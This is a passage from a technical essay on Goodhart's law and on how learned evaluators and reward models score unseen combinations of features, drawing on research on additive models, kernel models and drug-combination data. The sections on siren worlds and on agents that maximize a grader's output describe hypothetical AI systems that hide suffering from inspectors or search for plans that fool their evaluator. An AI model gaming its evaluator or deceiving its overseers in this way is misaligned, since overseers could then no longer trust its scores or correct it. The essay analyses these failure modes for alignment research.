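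Extremal Goodhart, where selection leaves the region in which the proxy works, has two forms. In model insufficiency, the evaluator has learned a simplification that works well enough on ordinary data, such as a low-degree polynomial that omits terms that are small in the observed region but matter more elsewhere. In the 25-feature example, the missing terms are the pairwise interactions. In a change in regime, even a correctly learned relationship fails beyond some boundary. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.

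Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises a measure of learning without anyone learning more. The intervention can also change the system. If a developer uses a model of wind speeds to place many windmills in one area, the windmills may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model.

In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how officials in Hanoi under French rule paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed and supply more tails.

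The two-pool example lies between the regressional and extremal variants. Within each pool, the score is the true value plus independent noise, as in the regressional model. But the optimizer loses value by moving from the familiar pool, where the correlation between score and true value is 0.995, to the unseen one, where it is 0.71. This shift to a region where the relationship is weaker also occurs in extremal Goodhart.

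The difference affects which remedies work. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart may be the easiest variant to beat, because the kind of Bayesian reasoning behind Smith and Winkler's correction deals with it. It likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the two-pool example, the correction is simple, but it requires the size of the error, which the developer has to estimate by extrapolating.

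The regressional part also has a milder worst case. As long as errors are independent and normal, a larger pool always raises the expected true value of its top candidate. In the 25-feature example, more search eventually made the winner worse than an average outcome. (Noise alone can also make further optimization harmful if very large errors are common enough, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove.)

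*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that its "regressional" category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure for control. The second objection has some merit, because in a single pool with normal noise the regularity doesn't collapse. A candidate in the unseen pool is worth half its score on average, whether the score is 1 or 5. With two pools, however, a regularity does fail. Someone who has seen only familiar candidates would have learned that the score nearly equals the true value, which is false for the candidate the optimizer picks.

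### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used a thought experiment to argue that a wide search can find outcomes that look as if someone had designed them to deceive. In it, an evil superintelligent AI can act only by proposing future worlds, which people inspect and accept or reject. The AI would propose what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but contains immense suffering, hidden at a level of detail that the inspectors never reach.

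The danger doesn't depend on an AI designing the world, because people who searched all possible worlds for the one that did best on their inspection could find a siren world that nobody had designed. Genuinely good worlds might outnumber siren worlds, since hiding suffering takes extra machinery. But Armstrong also worries about "marketing worlds", which hide no particular evil but where everything serves to impress the inspector. A world of puppets made to look happy could score higher than a truly happy one, where people wouldn't keep announcing their happiness in case someone was watching. Adding more checks doesn't solve this, because the search then favors worlds that pass all of them.

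Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could set a moderate standard and choose at random among the worlds that meet it, or take the first one they find. They could also consider only worlds that realistic choices would produce. Twenty-five yes/no decisions lead to 2^25, or about 34 million, possible worlds. Armstrong thinks these are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that itself optimizes for passing the inspection. A wider search finds better worlds but is also more likely to find deceptive ones. A thousand random worlds, for example, would probably include neither a marketing world nor a good one.

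A reader objected that lowering the standard doesn't by itself improve what people select, because it admits worlds that are worse than the top-scoring one as well as worlds that are better. The top-scoring world may not be the best, but that is no reason to think it is worse than a random world with a lower score. If the inspection is people's best estimate of how good a world is, its top choice is still their best bet. Armstrong replied that a marketing world probably is bad, because impressing the inspector uses up resources that could have made the world better. If people want apples but the inspection counts bananas, the world with the most bananas is likely to have no apples.

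Whether lowering the standard helps depends on how average true value changes as the score rises. In the unseen pool, average true value is always half the score. A random candidate among those scoring at least 3 is worth about 1.8, compared with 2.7 for the top one, so lowering the standard only loses value, as the reader said. But in the 25-feature example, lowering the standard from 24.3 to 10.4 raises the average true value from below zero to about 6, which is consistent with Armstrong's argument.

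The reader's argument therefore works only if the score is a good estimate near its maximum, but training makes it a good estimate only for outcomes similar to the examples. Armstrong's argument works only if the proxy and the goal compete for the same resources, which they may not always do.

Another reader thought the argument showed only that maximizing the wrong thing gives bad results. The reader accepted the reply that nobody has the right thing to maximize, but was still uneasy about remedies that pursue the wrong goal less effectively, and couldn't suggest anything better.

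### Agents that maximize a grader's output

Best-of-n and gradient ascent only look for high scores. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a capable AI agent whose only goal was a high score would actively search for inputs that fool the evaluator, which Turner calls a grader. Suppose designers who want diamonds train an agent to find plans that a grader rates highly for how many diamonds they would produce. If the training works, the agent's goal is high ratings, so a plan that tricks the grader into giving an enormous rating serves the agent better than any plan that makes diamonds. Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves.

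Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. In one version, the child cares only about how she would rate his plans. At first he works hard because she rates hard work highly. Then he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher. As he becomes far more intelligent, he searches his mental model of her for further flaws. He finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees gets a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. In the other version, the child values hard work itself, so he has no reason to look for such tricks.

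This argument still allows for evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds like the most fun is using a grader, but isn't trying to find whatever would produce the highest possible rating. Turner accepts that such a person will sometimes choose badly because of the optimizer's curse. The errors should usually be small when there are only a few ordinary plans to choose from.

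Choosing between the two pools, an agent that wants a high score takes the unseen candidate at 5.4 and has no reason to correct the score. But an agent that wants high true value, and knows its estimates are less reliable for unseen combinations, would correct the score and take the familiar candidate. Turner expects capable agents that can reflect on their own thinking to behave similarly. An agent that valued diamonds would predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgment would produce fewer diamonds, so it would avoid that search.

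Critics replied that the same selection argument applies to values that training has instilled imperfectly. In the parable, the child might come to value difficult challenges instead of success at school, so he would enroll in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Designers who reward an agent for plans that yield pretty, transparent rocks might get diamonds at first and later a universe full of quartz. A capable agent would search hard for plans that serve the wrong value. By reflecting, it would correct its errors about what it values, but it would have no reason to correct the value itself. The critics concluded that a comparison of the two designs should consider how likely each is to go wrong in training, as well as how each behaves if training succeeds.

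Turner answers that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning are both likely to do well at school. A person's liking for candy consists of many small influences on decisions, and someone who lost one of them would still like candy. Turner argues that a grader, unlike a value, has to be right about every plan the agent can think of, because the agent searches for the grader's mistakes. A value guides the search, so nothing inside the agent is trying to exploit the value's flaws. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

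One critic countered that a grader only needs to be good enough that the agent can't find its errors. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject plans that would make the agent more intelligent without also improving the grader. An agent with its own values would need similar caution about changing itself, and designers would have to train that caution into it. They would also need a good evaluator during training, since mistakenly rewarding a picture of diamonds could teach the agent to value pictures.

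Another critic pointed out that people hold their own values and still fall for cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as that society does, and could encounter harmful ideas just as often. Turner replied that other people had shaped most of these ideas to win converts, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

Turner also agreed that some changes in the strength of an agent's values could abruptly change its behavior, and called this a key source of danger. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often small errors in an agent's values have large effects. The parables can't settle this, because each starts from a particular answer.

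## What training data can settle about an unseen combination

To correct scores for the optimizer's curse, a developer has to know how large the evaluator's errors are on unseen combinations. Training examples alone put no limit on these errors, whatever the evaluator's architecture. Any limit has to come from an assumption about how the features combine.

### Terms that the data leave free

For features x_1 to x_p, we can write the earlier split of an outcome's value as

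v(x) = v_0 + Σ v_j(x_j) + Σ v_jk(x_j, x_k) + higher terms.

Here v_0 is the value when every feature is zero, and v_j(x_j) is the change from raising feature j alone. The interactions are the pair terms v_jk and the higher terms, which cover three or more features. Each interaction is zero whenever any of its features is zero.

If each training example has at most one active feature, every interaction term is zero throughout the training data. The examples then determine v_0 and the single-feature terms but are compatible with any pair terms. In the two-drug example, the evaluator a + b + c·ab fits every single-drug patient exactly for any c. It gives the pair (1, 1) a score of 2 + c, and the true value of c is −4. Evaluators with c = 100 and c = −100 give the same scores on all the training data but differ by 200 on this pair.

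More single-drug patients or a larger network would not help. A learning procedure that receives only these patients' records produces the same evaluator whether the true c is −4 or 4. The pair is worth −2 if c is −4 and 6 if c is 4, so any score is off by at least 4 in one of these cases.

If we assume a limit on how fast the value changes with dose, we get a finite range for the combination. Suppose we know that a small change in either dose changes the value by at most three times as much. One drug at full dose is worth 1, so adding a full dose of the other could bring the value to anything from −2 to 4. But the limit of three can't come from the single-drug data, where the slope is always 1. Assuming a limit of 1 would give a range from 0 to 2, which excludes the true value of −2.

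Testing some combinations still leaves the effects of others undetermined. With twenty yes/no features, tests of all 190 pairs determine the interaction terms for pairs, but leave 1,048,365 terms for three or more features undetermined. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models that predict how data change with conditions such as a drug treatment. The effect of an unseen condition can change arbitrarily without changing any observed distribution, unless an assumption ties that condition to the observed ones.

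If the twenty features are known to interact only in pairs, 211 tests (the baseline, 20 single features and 190 pairs) determine the values of all 1,048,576 combinations. Yi and colleagues prove a version of this for probability distributions, under some technical conditions. They assume that the logarithm of the probability density is a sum of terms, one for each set of features on a known list, and that the list includes every subset of each set on it. Two models that agree on the observed data for every set on the list then agree for all combinations.

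### Sums of separate contributions

The simplest assumption is that features don't interact, or at least that separate groups of features don't interact with each other. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves that a sum of functions, one of any shape for each group, can then extrapolate to new combinations. The distribution of each group must stay similar between training and use, although the way the groups occur together may change much more. The covariance of the features must also be well conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is almost predictable from the others.

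The condition on covariance matters even when the true value is additive. Suppose the true value is a + b, and every training patient takes equal doses of the two drugs. The additive evaluator 3a − b fits these patients perfectly, but it gives a full dose of A alone a score of 3 instead of 1. A high but imperfect correlation can also cause large errors. For a linear evaluator of two features with equal variance and correlation ρ, the mean squared error can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) when the features become uncorrelated, which is 2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 100 for 0.99.

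Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized", but note that without further assumptions even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the training support. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) report in *Engression* that Dong and Ma showed that two-layer networks can agree perfectly on one distribution and differ sharply on a wider one.

These results take the features as given. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that have to discover the features from images. A decoder is a function that turns a short description, such as the positions of two balls, into an image. It is additive if the image is a sum of separate images, one for each object. Suppose the training images show each ball at every height but never both balls high at once. An additive decoder that reproduces the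 training images exactly can still generate the missing scene. More generally, it can generate any combination of object positions, as long as each object's position appears somewhere in the training images.

The positions can be correlated in training, and the region they cover can have almost any shape. But the region must have some volume everywhere, and each object's image must depend on its position in a sufficiently nonlinear way. Data like those from the single-drug patients would not qualify, because their doses lie on two lines. In simulations, a decoder without the additive structure failed to extrapolate.

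Real images often aren't sums of one image per object, because one object can hide another. Programs that learn to separate objects typically use masks, which divide each pixel among the objects. One ball's share of a pixel then depends on where the other ball is. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that an additive decoder can't represent this dependence.

They also point out that their results cover separate effects that multiply, since logarithms turn a product into a sum. Whether an interaction exists can therefore depend on the scale. If each of two drugs halves a tumor and together they leave a quarter of it, the drugs don't interact on a logarithmic scale. They do interact on the original scale, because adding the two reductions would predict that the tumor disappears. Single-drug data fit both scales equally well, so someone who assumes that effects add also has to choose the scale.

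### Additive energies

An additive decoder produces exactly one image for each description. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use a weaker assumption that allows many different images for the same description. If z_1 to z_m are attributes such as the type of bird and the background, the probability density of an image x is

p(x | z) = exp(−E_1(x, z_1) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z).

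Each energy E_i measures how poorly the image fits one attribute, and Z(z) makes the total probability 1. The energies can be complicated functions of the whole image, as long as the total energy is their sum across attributes.

One of their examples uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on different backgrounds. The training data contain waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the missing group's density is

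log p(landbird, land) − log p(landbird, water) + log p(waterbird, water).

This works because the landbird and water energies cancel. In the two-drug example, the same arithmetic, v(1, 0) + v(0, 1) − v(0, 0), gives the additive evaluator's score for the two drugs together. That score is wrong because the assumption behind the arithmetic is false in that example.

Three groups are enough here, but two may not be. If the training data had only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, bird and background would always change together, and no calculation could separate their energies. Mahajan and colleagues define exactly which combinations a training set reaches. They represent each combination as a list of zeros and ones that marks its attribute values. A combination is reachable if its list is a weighted sum of the lists for observed combinations, with weights that add up to 1. They show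 that additive energies give no guarantee for any other combination.

The reachable set can grow quickly. Suppose there are m attributes, each with d possible values. If d is sufficiently large, 2c(md + d ln d) randomly drawn combinations reach all d^m combinations with a probability above 1 − 1/c. For six attributes with ten values each, about 1,660 random combinations reach all one million with a probability above 90%, assuming d = 10 is large enough for this theorem. A planned design needs only 55, which are a baseline and the 54 combinations that differ from it in one attribute.

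To test the method, the researchers removed one group at a time from the training data and measured accuracy on the group each classifier handled worst. On Waterbirds, this accuracy averaged 43.0% with ordinary training and 78.7% with their method. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it averaged 7.5% with ordinary training and 58.7% with their method. With no group removed, their method reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 74.7% on MultiNLI, so the additive structure made up for much, but not all, of the missing data.

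Part of the improvement came from calculating a suitable offset for the missing group. The classifier has to estimate the effect of the constant Z(z) separately because Z(z) is not a sum over attributes. Keeping the offsets from training instead reduced accuracy on Waterbirds to 55.7%.

### Learning about interactions from noise

All these results either exclude interactions or require training data that cover them. In August 2026, Šola and colleagues proved that data with one active feature at a time can sometimes determine interactions. Their method uses the whole distribution of outcomes at each dose, not just the average.

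The idea comes from Shen and Meinshausen, who studied single features outside their training range. Suppose the highest recorded dose of a drug is 1, but patients absorb it differently, so that it acts like 0.8 in one patient and 1.3 in another. If the outcome is a function g of this effective dose, some of the recorded outcomes show the effect of a dose of 1.3. This works because the noise is added before the function is applied, as in g(x + noise). If the noise is instead measurement error added afterward, as in g(x) + noise, the outcomes at that dose scatter around g(1) and contain no information about g(1.3).

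The function must also be monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls. A patient's rank among others on the same dose then corresponds to the rank of that patient's noise. More noise can help because it reveals more of the function.

Šola and colleagues apply this to several features with the model

Y = Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ g_k(β_k·x + h_k(ε)).

The f_j are separate contributions. Each g_k is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of features, β_k·x, plus a noise term that depends on a normally distributed ε. Features inside the same g_k interact because the function is nonlinear.

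In a constructed example, the outcome is exp(a + b + ε), where ε has a standard deviation of 1. The training data again contain only patients on one drug or none.

| Treatment | Median outcome | 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Full dose of A or B alone | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Full dose of both | 7.4 | 20.1 |

The 84th percentile corresponds to noise one standard deviation above its median. A typical patient on one drug has the same outcome as an untreated patient at the 84th percentile, so a full dose of either drug has the same effect as one standard deviation of noise. A typical patient on both drugs should therefore have the same outcome as a patient at the 84th percentile on one drug, which is 7.4. Adding the single-drug medians would give only 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4.

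The theorem covers every combination within the product of the observed ranges. It requires the whole interaction part to strictly increase with ε and the noise terms to be unbounded in both directions. Each interaction must involve a different set of at least two features. The g_k must be built from exponentials and polynomials but not be polynomials themselves. The noise terms of different interactions must grow at different rates.

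These conditions exclude the original two-drug example, because its outcomes contain no noise and its interaction, −4ab, equals −2(a + b)² + 2a² + 2b², which uses a polynomial g. In simulations with 40 features and a few product interactions, the new method's squared error was only about 5% lower than an additive network's. When a smooth, always increasing function replaced the products, the new method's error was 23% lower.

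### Results on drug combinations

Šola and colleagues also tested the method on two collections of laboratory experiments that measured how well cancer cells survive under drugs. They trained on single drugs and predicted the effects of combinations. One collection, from Merck, covers 38 compounds, with 11,856 single-drug measurements for training and 358,560 combination measurements for testing. The other, ALMANAC, covers 101 drugs and has more than a million measurements of each kind. The table gives mean squared errors divided by the variance of the single-drug responses.

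| Method | Merck | ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| Šola and colleagues' method | 1.045 | 0.820 |
| Additive network | 1.675 | 0.731 |
| Shen and Meinshausen's method | 1.477 | 0.863 |
| Ordinary network | 2.519 | 0.807 |

On the Merck data, the new method's error was 38% lower than the additive network's, but its typical error was still about one standard deviation of the single-drug responses. On ALMANAC, the additive network was best, and the new method's error was 12% higher. Modeling interactions therefore helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, and there was no obvious sign in the single-drug data of which to expect.

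The method learned from about 40 runs of a small neural network that each varied one training setting, then predicted how the network performs when several settings change together. It had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and Šola and colleagues have not worked out how the error shrinks as a real dataset grows. They also don't know how well the method works when its assumptions are only approximately true, and their software doesn't enforce all of them.

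### How far the data can test the assumptions

Data on single features can refute some assumptions about noise. In the exponential example, the logarithm of the outcome has the same spread at every dose. If no transformation of the outcome gave the dose groups the same spread and shape, a model of the form g(a + b + noise) would be wrong.

Passing this check doesn't confirm the model, however. Suppose the outcome is instead

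exp(a + ε) + exp(b + ε) − exp(ε).

For a patient on A alone, b is zero and the last two terms cancel, which leaves exp(a + ε). The same happens for B, so this formula gives exactly the same distribution as exp(a + b + ε) for every single-drug patient. But each patient's response to both drugs is now the sum of that patient's separate responses, and the median outcome on both drugs is 4.4 instead of 7.4. The theorem excludes this formula by assuming that noise enters only through interactions, an assumption that single-drug data cannot test.

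Šola and colleagues construct similar cases to show why they need their conditions. In one case, two models match on all single-feature data but attribute the interactions to different sets of features. The number of interaction terms is also hard to choose, because in their simulations some numbers gave lower errors on combinations, but the training error did not reflect the difference.

Additivity can be tested once the data include enough combinations. The three observed groups in the Waterbirds example, which has two yes/no features, cannot test it because an additive function can fit any three values. Two features with three levels each have nine combinations, and an additive function has five adjustable numbers, so measuring eight of the nine leaves three independent checks. If all three succeed, additivity is more plausible for the ninth combination, but it could still have an interaction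 of its own.

Sometimes the data contain the necessary information but the evaluator fails to use it. In the 25-feature example, all the features vary together in the starting data, but the additive evaluator has no terms for the 300 pairwise interactions. Adding those terms would give the evaluator 326 adjustable numbers, all of which could be determined from 326 suitable examples without measurement error.

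## How trained networks score unseen combinations

Data on single features are compatible with any score for an unseen combination, but a trained network still gives the combination one score. For some networks, we can derive that score from how they represent their inputs. Such a network can learn every interaction in its training data and still score a new pair of features as if they did not interact.

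### Scores built from similarities

A kernel model scores a new input x by comparing it with each training example x_i:

f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i).

K(x, x_i) is the similarity between inputs x and x_i, and a_i is the weight that training gives to example x_i. A network works this way if it turns each input into a fixed list of numbers, called a representation, and training adjusts only the weights in a final weighted sum of those numbers. Very wide networks behave similarly even when training adjusts all their weights.

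In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study kernel models whose inputs consist of separate components, such as a color and a shape. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square, and less similar to a blue square. They call such representations compositionally structured and consider them the best case for generalizing to new combinations.

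With two components, similarity has only three possible values: κ_0, κ_1 and κ_2 for inputs that share zero, one or both components. Suppose the red circle is an unseen combination. No training example shares both its components, so each example contributes a_i κ_1 if it is red or a circle and a_i κ_0 if it is neither. Collecting the terms gives

f(red circle) = κ_0 (sum of all weights) + (κ_1 − κ_0)(sum of weights of red examples) + (κ_1 − κ_0)(sum of weights of circles).

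The second term depends only on the color and the third only on the shape, so the score is a sum of separate contributions. If the training data had contained a red circle, that example would have added a_i κ_2, an amount specific to this pair. These amounts let the model fit any interaction in its training data, but they do not carry over to other pairs.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove the general version for any number of components. The score adds one value for each component or combination of components that the new input shares with some training example. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. If the first two of an input's three components appeared together in training, but the third appeared only without them, the score is the sum of four values, one for each component and one for the pair.

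In the two-drug example, suppose each dose is either 0 or 1. The training treatments are neither drug (value 0), A alone (value 1) and B alone (value 1). If the representation encodes only the separate doses, the model gives both drugs together a score of 2, but the true value is −2.

### Memorization leak

Most networks also represent pairs of components to some extent. Let s be the share of the representation that encodes each component in a pair. If the representation encodes only single components, s is 0.5, and if it also encodes pairs, s is lower. Training that starts from zero weights finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data. It therefore spreads the task over all the numbers in the representation, including those that respond to one exact pair and are useless for a new one. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting distortion a memorization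 leak.

If inputs with nothing in common have zero similarity, the equations for the two-drug example give the pair a score of 2s/(1 − 2s²). This is 2 when s is 0.5, 1.18 when s is 0.4 and 0.43 when s is 0.2. The score is never negative, so it never reflects the harm. An optimizer would choose the pair over a single drug, which scores 1, when s is above about 0.37. For the beneficial combination discussed earlier, where each drug alone is worth −0.5 and both together are worth 2, the same equations give a score between −1 and 0.

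The leak also causes errors when the true value is perfectly additive. In one task, symbols have hidden values from −4 to 4, and the model has to add the values of two symbols. For this kind of task, the model multiplies the correct answer for every unseen pair by

m = ps/(1 + (p − 2)s),

where p is the number of symbols that training showed with every possible partner. With s at 0.4, m is 0.67 for one such symbol, 0.80 for two and 0.89 for four. In the first case, a pair worth 7 gets a score of 4.7. An optimizer would still rank the unseen pairs correctly against each other, but it would undervalue the good ones compared with familiar pairs.

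Depth makes the leak worse. In a random network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, more of the representation encodes complete combinations of features as the layers get deeper. In the limit of infinite depth, the network becomes a lookup table for its training data.

### Shortcut bias

Training can also find the wrong sum. In another task from Lippl and Stachenfeld, each input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature decides the answer. Three of each feature's six values mean yes, and the other three mean no. A conjunction-wise sum can solve this task by assigning one number to each pairing of a context and a feature value, and the training data include all of these pairings.

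The hardest version leaves out every case where the first feature means no and the second means yes. In the remaining cases, the answer is yes two-thirds of the time in the first context and no two-thirds of the time in the second. A model can get two-thirds of the training cases right from the context alone and memorize the rest, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer for every held-out case. Kernel models got either all or none of the held-out cases right. In the hardest version, they succeeded only if they represented pairs of components strongly relative to single components. Many more representations succeeded in an easier version, where the context predicts the answer in only 9/16 of the training cases.

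### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks on these tasks. Each input combined several small pictures, and each picture's category served as a component. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on handwritten digits, with 20,000 examples for addition and 30,000 for the context task. They trained residual networks, whose layers add corrections to their inputs, and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on 40,000 examples made from small color photographs.

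All three kinds of network showed the leak, with average answers for unseen pairs that were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too close to zero. For the convolutional networks, showing more symbols with every partner reduced the distortion, as the formula predicts. In the context task, all three scored above chance on the easier versions and below chance on the hardest. A conjunction-wise sum generally explained more than 95% of the variance in the convolutional networks' answers to this task, though less when the digits were close together.

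The match is only qualitative, because the theorem assumes fixed representations and training changed the convolutional networks' representations substantially. Networks whose representations change can also generalize in ways the theorem rules out for fixed ones. In one task, items belong to hidden groups, and the network must classify whether two items are in the same group. A network trained on examples where A matches B and B matches C should also classify A and C as a match. Adding a separate value for each item cannot do this, and kernel models failed. ReLU networks with small initial weights succeeded because training gave members of the same group identical internal weights. Convolutional networks also improved on this task when the digits were far enough apart.

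This solution requires training examples that show each item in other pairs. The two-drug data contain no combinations, so a network cannot learn a similar pattern from them.

### Features beyond their training range

ReLU networks also tend to extrapolate linearly outside their training range, which can cause errors even when features don't interact. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simple ReLU networks on various functions. Outside the training data, the predictions became linear almost immediately along any straight line away from the origin, and a linear fit explained more than 99% of their variance in every case. The researchers also proved that the slope approaches a constant for very wide two-layer networks.

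Suppose a dose x contributes x − x²/2, which peaks at a dose of 1, but the highest dose in the training data is 0.8. The contribution there is 0.48 and is still rising at a rate of 0.2. A network that continued at this rate would score a dose of 3 at 0.92, although the true value is −1.5. The score would keep rising with the dose, so an optimizer would choose the largest dose available. A range check would catch this error because that dose is outside the training range.

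The networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues prove the linear result for wide two-layer networks with enough data. Errors were much larger when one feature was constant in the training data or some features took only negative values. The researchers point out that correlated features leave gaps of this kind. If camels appear only in deserts, for instance, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and a network may extrapolate incorrectly even if the true function is linear.

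Two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic function well, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers of the input. A network's extrapolation is therefore reliable mainly when its architecture produces functions of the same form as the true one, and it may not be possible to tell from the training data whether it does.

### Training objectives that help networks combine features

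An evaluator also has to recognize the features of a new combination before scoring it. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that the accuracy of vision models fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. More varied training combinations improved the results. Models that generalized well represented an image roughly as a sum of separate parts, one for each feature. With this structure, two training combinations for each feature value are enough for perfect recognition. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that certain pairs of features were consistently difficult across several datasets and network designs.

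*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) examines which design choices help image generators combine features. The researchers compared a diffusion model, which produces continuous numbers, with MaskGIT, which chooses from a fixed list of image codes. The diffusion model drew unseen combinations much more reliably. By changing one design choice at a time, the researchers traced most of the difference to the training objective. Training MaskGIT to predict a continuous distribution instead of choosing among codes brought a large improvement, while the image compression method and the use of masking mattered little.

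Randomly omitting each label 10% of the time in training also caused the diffusion model to fail on several unseen combinations, even though the test requests specified every feature. Adding a second, continuous objective to MaskGIT recovered part of the lost ability.

In driving videos, the continuous model also produced the held-out combinations of time of day and turn direction more often, with relative gains of 161% and 207%, though accuracy remained modest. In a small experiment, versions of a Llama language model learned two rules for card arithmetic separately and were tested on problems that required both. The version that reasoned with continuous internal states got 12.33% right, compared with 4.87% for the one that wrote out its steps.

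It is unclear what this implies for evaluators of language model answers. These usually output one continuous score, but they learn it from choices between two answers, and the underlying language model was trained to predict discrete pieces of text. A network could also recognize a new combination correctly and still score it wrongly. For example, it could recognize both drugs in a prescription but add up their separate benefits, even if the drugs are harmful together.

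### The pretraining objection

The main objection to applying the theorem widely is that modern evaluators are built on pretrained models. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers, usually begins as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Its representation may place two drugs close together because a medical article warns against combining them. Similarity then depends on more than the number of shared components, and the theorem no longer applies.

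The final step in a trained network's scoring is often still a weighted sum. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) writes each reward score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a shared representation. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained the weights of such a sum on 10,000 pairs of answers while keeping the representation from a Llama model fixed. The resulting scorer is a kernel model, but its representation comes from pretraining.

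Suppose pretraining has produced a feature h that is 1 for dangerous drug mixtures and 0 otherwise. The reward model then scores a treatment as a + b + wh, where w is a learned weight. In single-drug data h is always 0, so if w starts at 0, training leaves it there and the two drugs together still score 2. If the training data also contain other dangerous mixtures with low ratings, w becomes negative, and a weight of −4 gives the pair its true value of −2. Pretraining therefore helps if it produces the right feature and the labeled examples give that feature a suitable weight.

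A language model prompted to grade answers may need no labeled examples, because it can apply a written warning directly. The objection is therefore strongest for well-documented interactions, such as the one between opioids and benzodiazepines, and weaker for combinations that nobody has tried or described.

A direct test would train a reward model on some combinations of interacting attributes and measure its scores on the others. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test for reward models or judges. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 examples with diverse preferences and described their generalization as "largely unexplored", but it did not hold out combinations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), some models learned that a robot should avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. Their training data included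 both open and closed cups, so the result shows that a learned reward can represent an interaction, but not that it can infer an unseen one. In the experiment with the fixed Llama representation, the model generalized well only when the training comparisons adequately covered the test comparisons.

Lippl and Stachenfeld took 1,800 image models that had learned to represent simple shapes without labels and trained final weighted sums on top of them. Averaged over 50 versions of each task, the answers were still close to conjunction-wise sums, and no model reliably solved the task with hidden groups. These models are far smaller than language models and learned from much narrower data.

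### Pretrained models of cells and DNA

Biologists have run closer tests on pretrained models of cells. They change the activity of two genes, and a model predicts how the activity of other genes responds. An additive baseline sums the effects of changing each gene alone.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five pretrained models and two other deep networks. They fine-tuned the models on 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, then tested them on 62 other pairs. Every model had a substantially larger error than a baseline that adds the effects of the two single-gene changes. None identified interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change from an untreated cell.

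In predictions of the effects of single-gene changes, pretraining on large collections of ordinary cell data helped only slightly, but a linear model pretrained on other gene-change experiments beat all the alternatives. Pretraining can therefore help, at least when the data comes from a closely related task.

*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) examines gene pairs that never appeared together in training, though each gene appeared separately. The table gives, for two datasets, the share of test cases in which each method beat the additive baseline. Ridge is a simple linear method, and scGPT is a pretrained cell model.

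| Method | Norman data | Joung–Zhang data |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 60 of 75 | 18 of 44 |
| CPA | 11 of 75 | 29 of 44 |
| Transformer | 8 of 75 | 20 of 44 |
| scGPT | 6 of 75 | 13 of 44 |
| GEARS | 0 of 75 | 0 of 44 |

These networks added corrections for interactions, whereas a kernel model would just add the separate effects. The corrections often made the networks' predictions worse. For GEARS on the Norman data, the size of the correction had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the error. A standard measure of distance from the training data had almost no correlation with the error (−0.08), because both genes had appeared in the training data. The size of the correction predicted error much less well when Gao measured errors only on the 20 most relevant genes.

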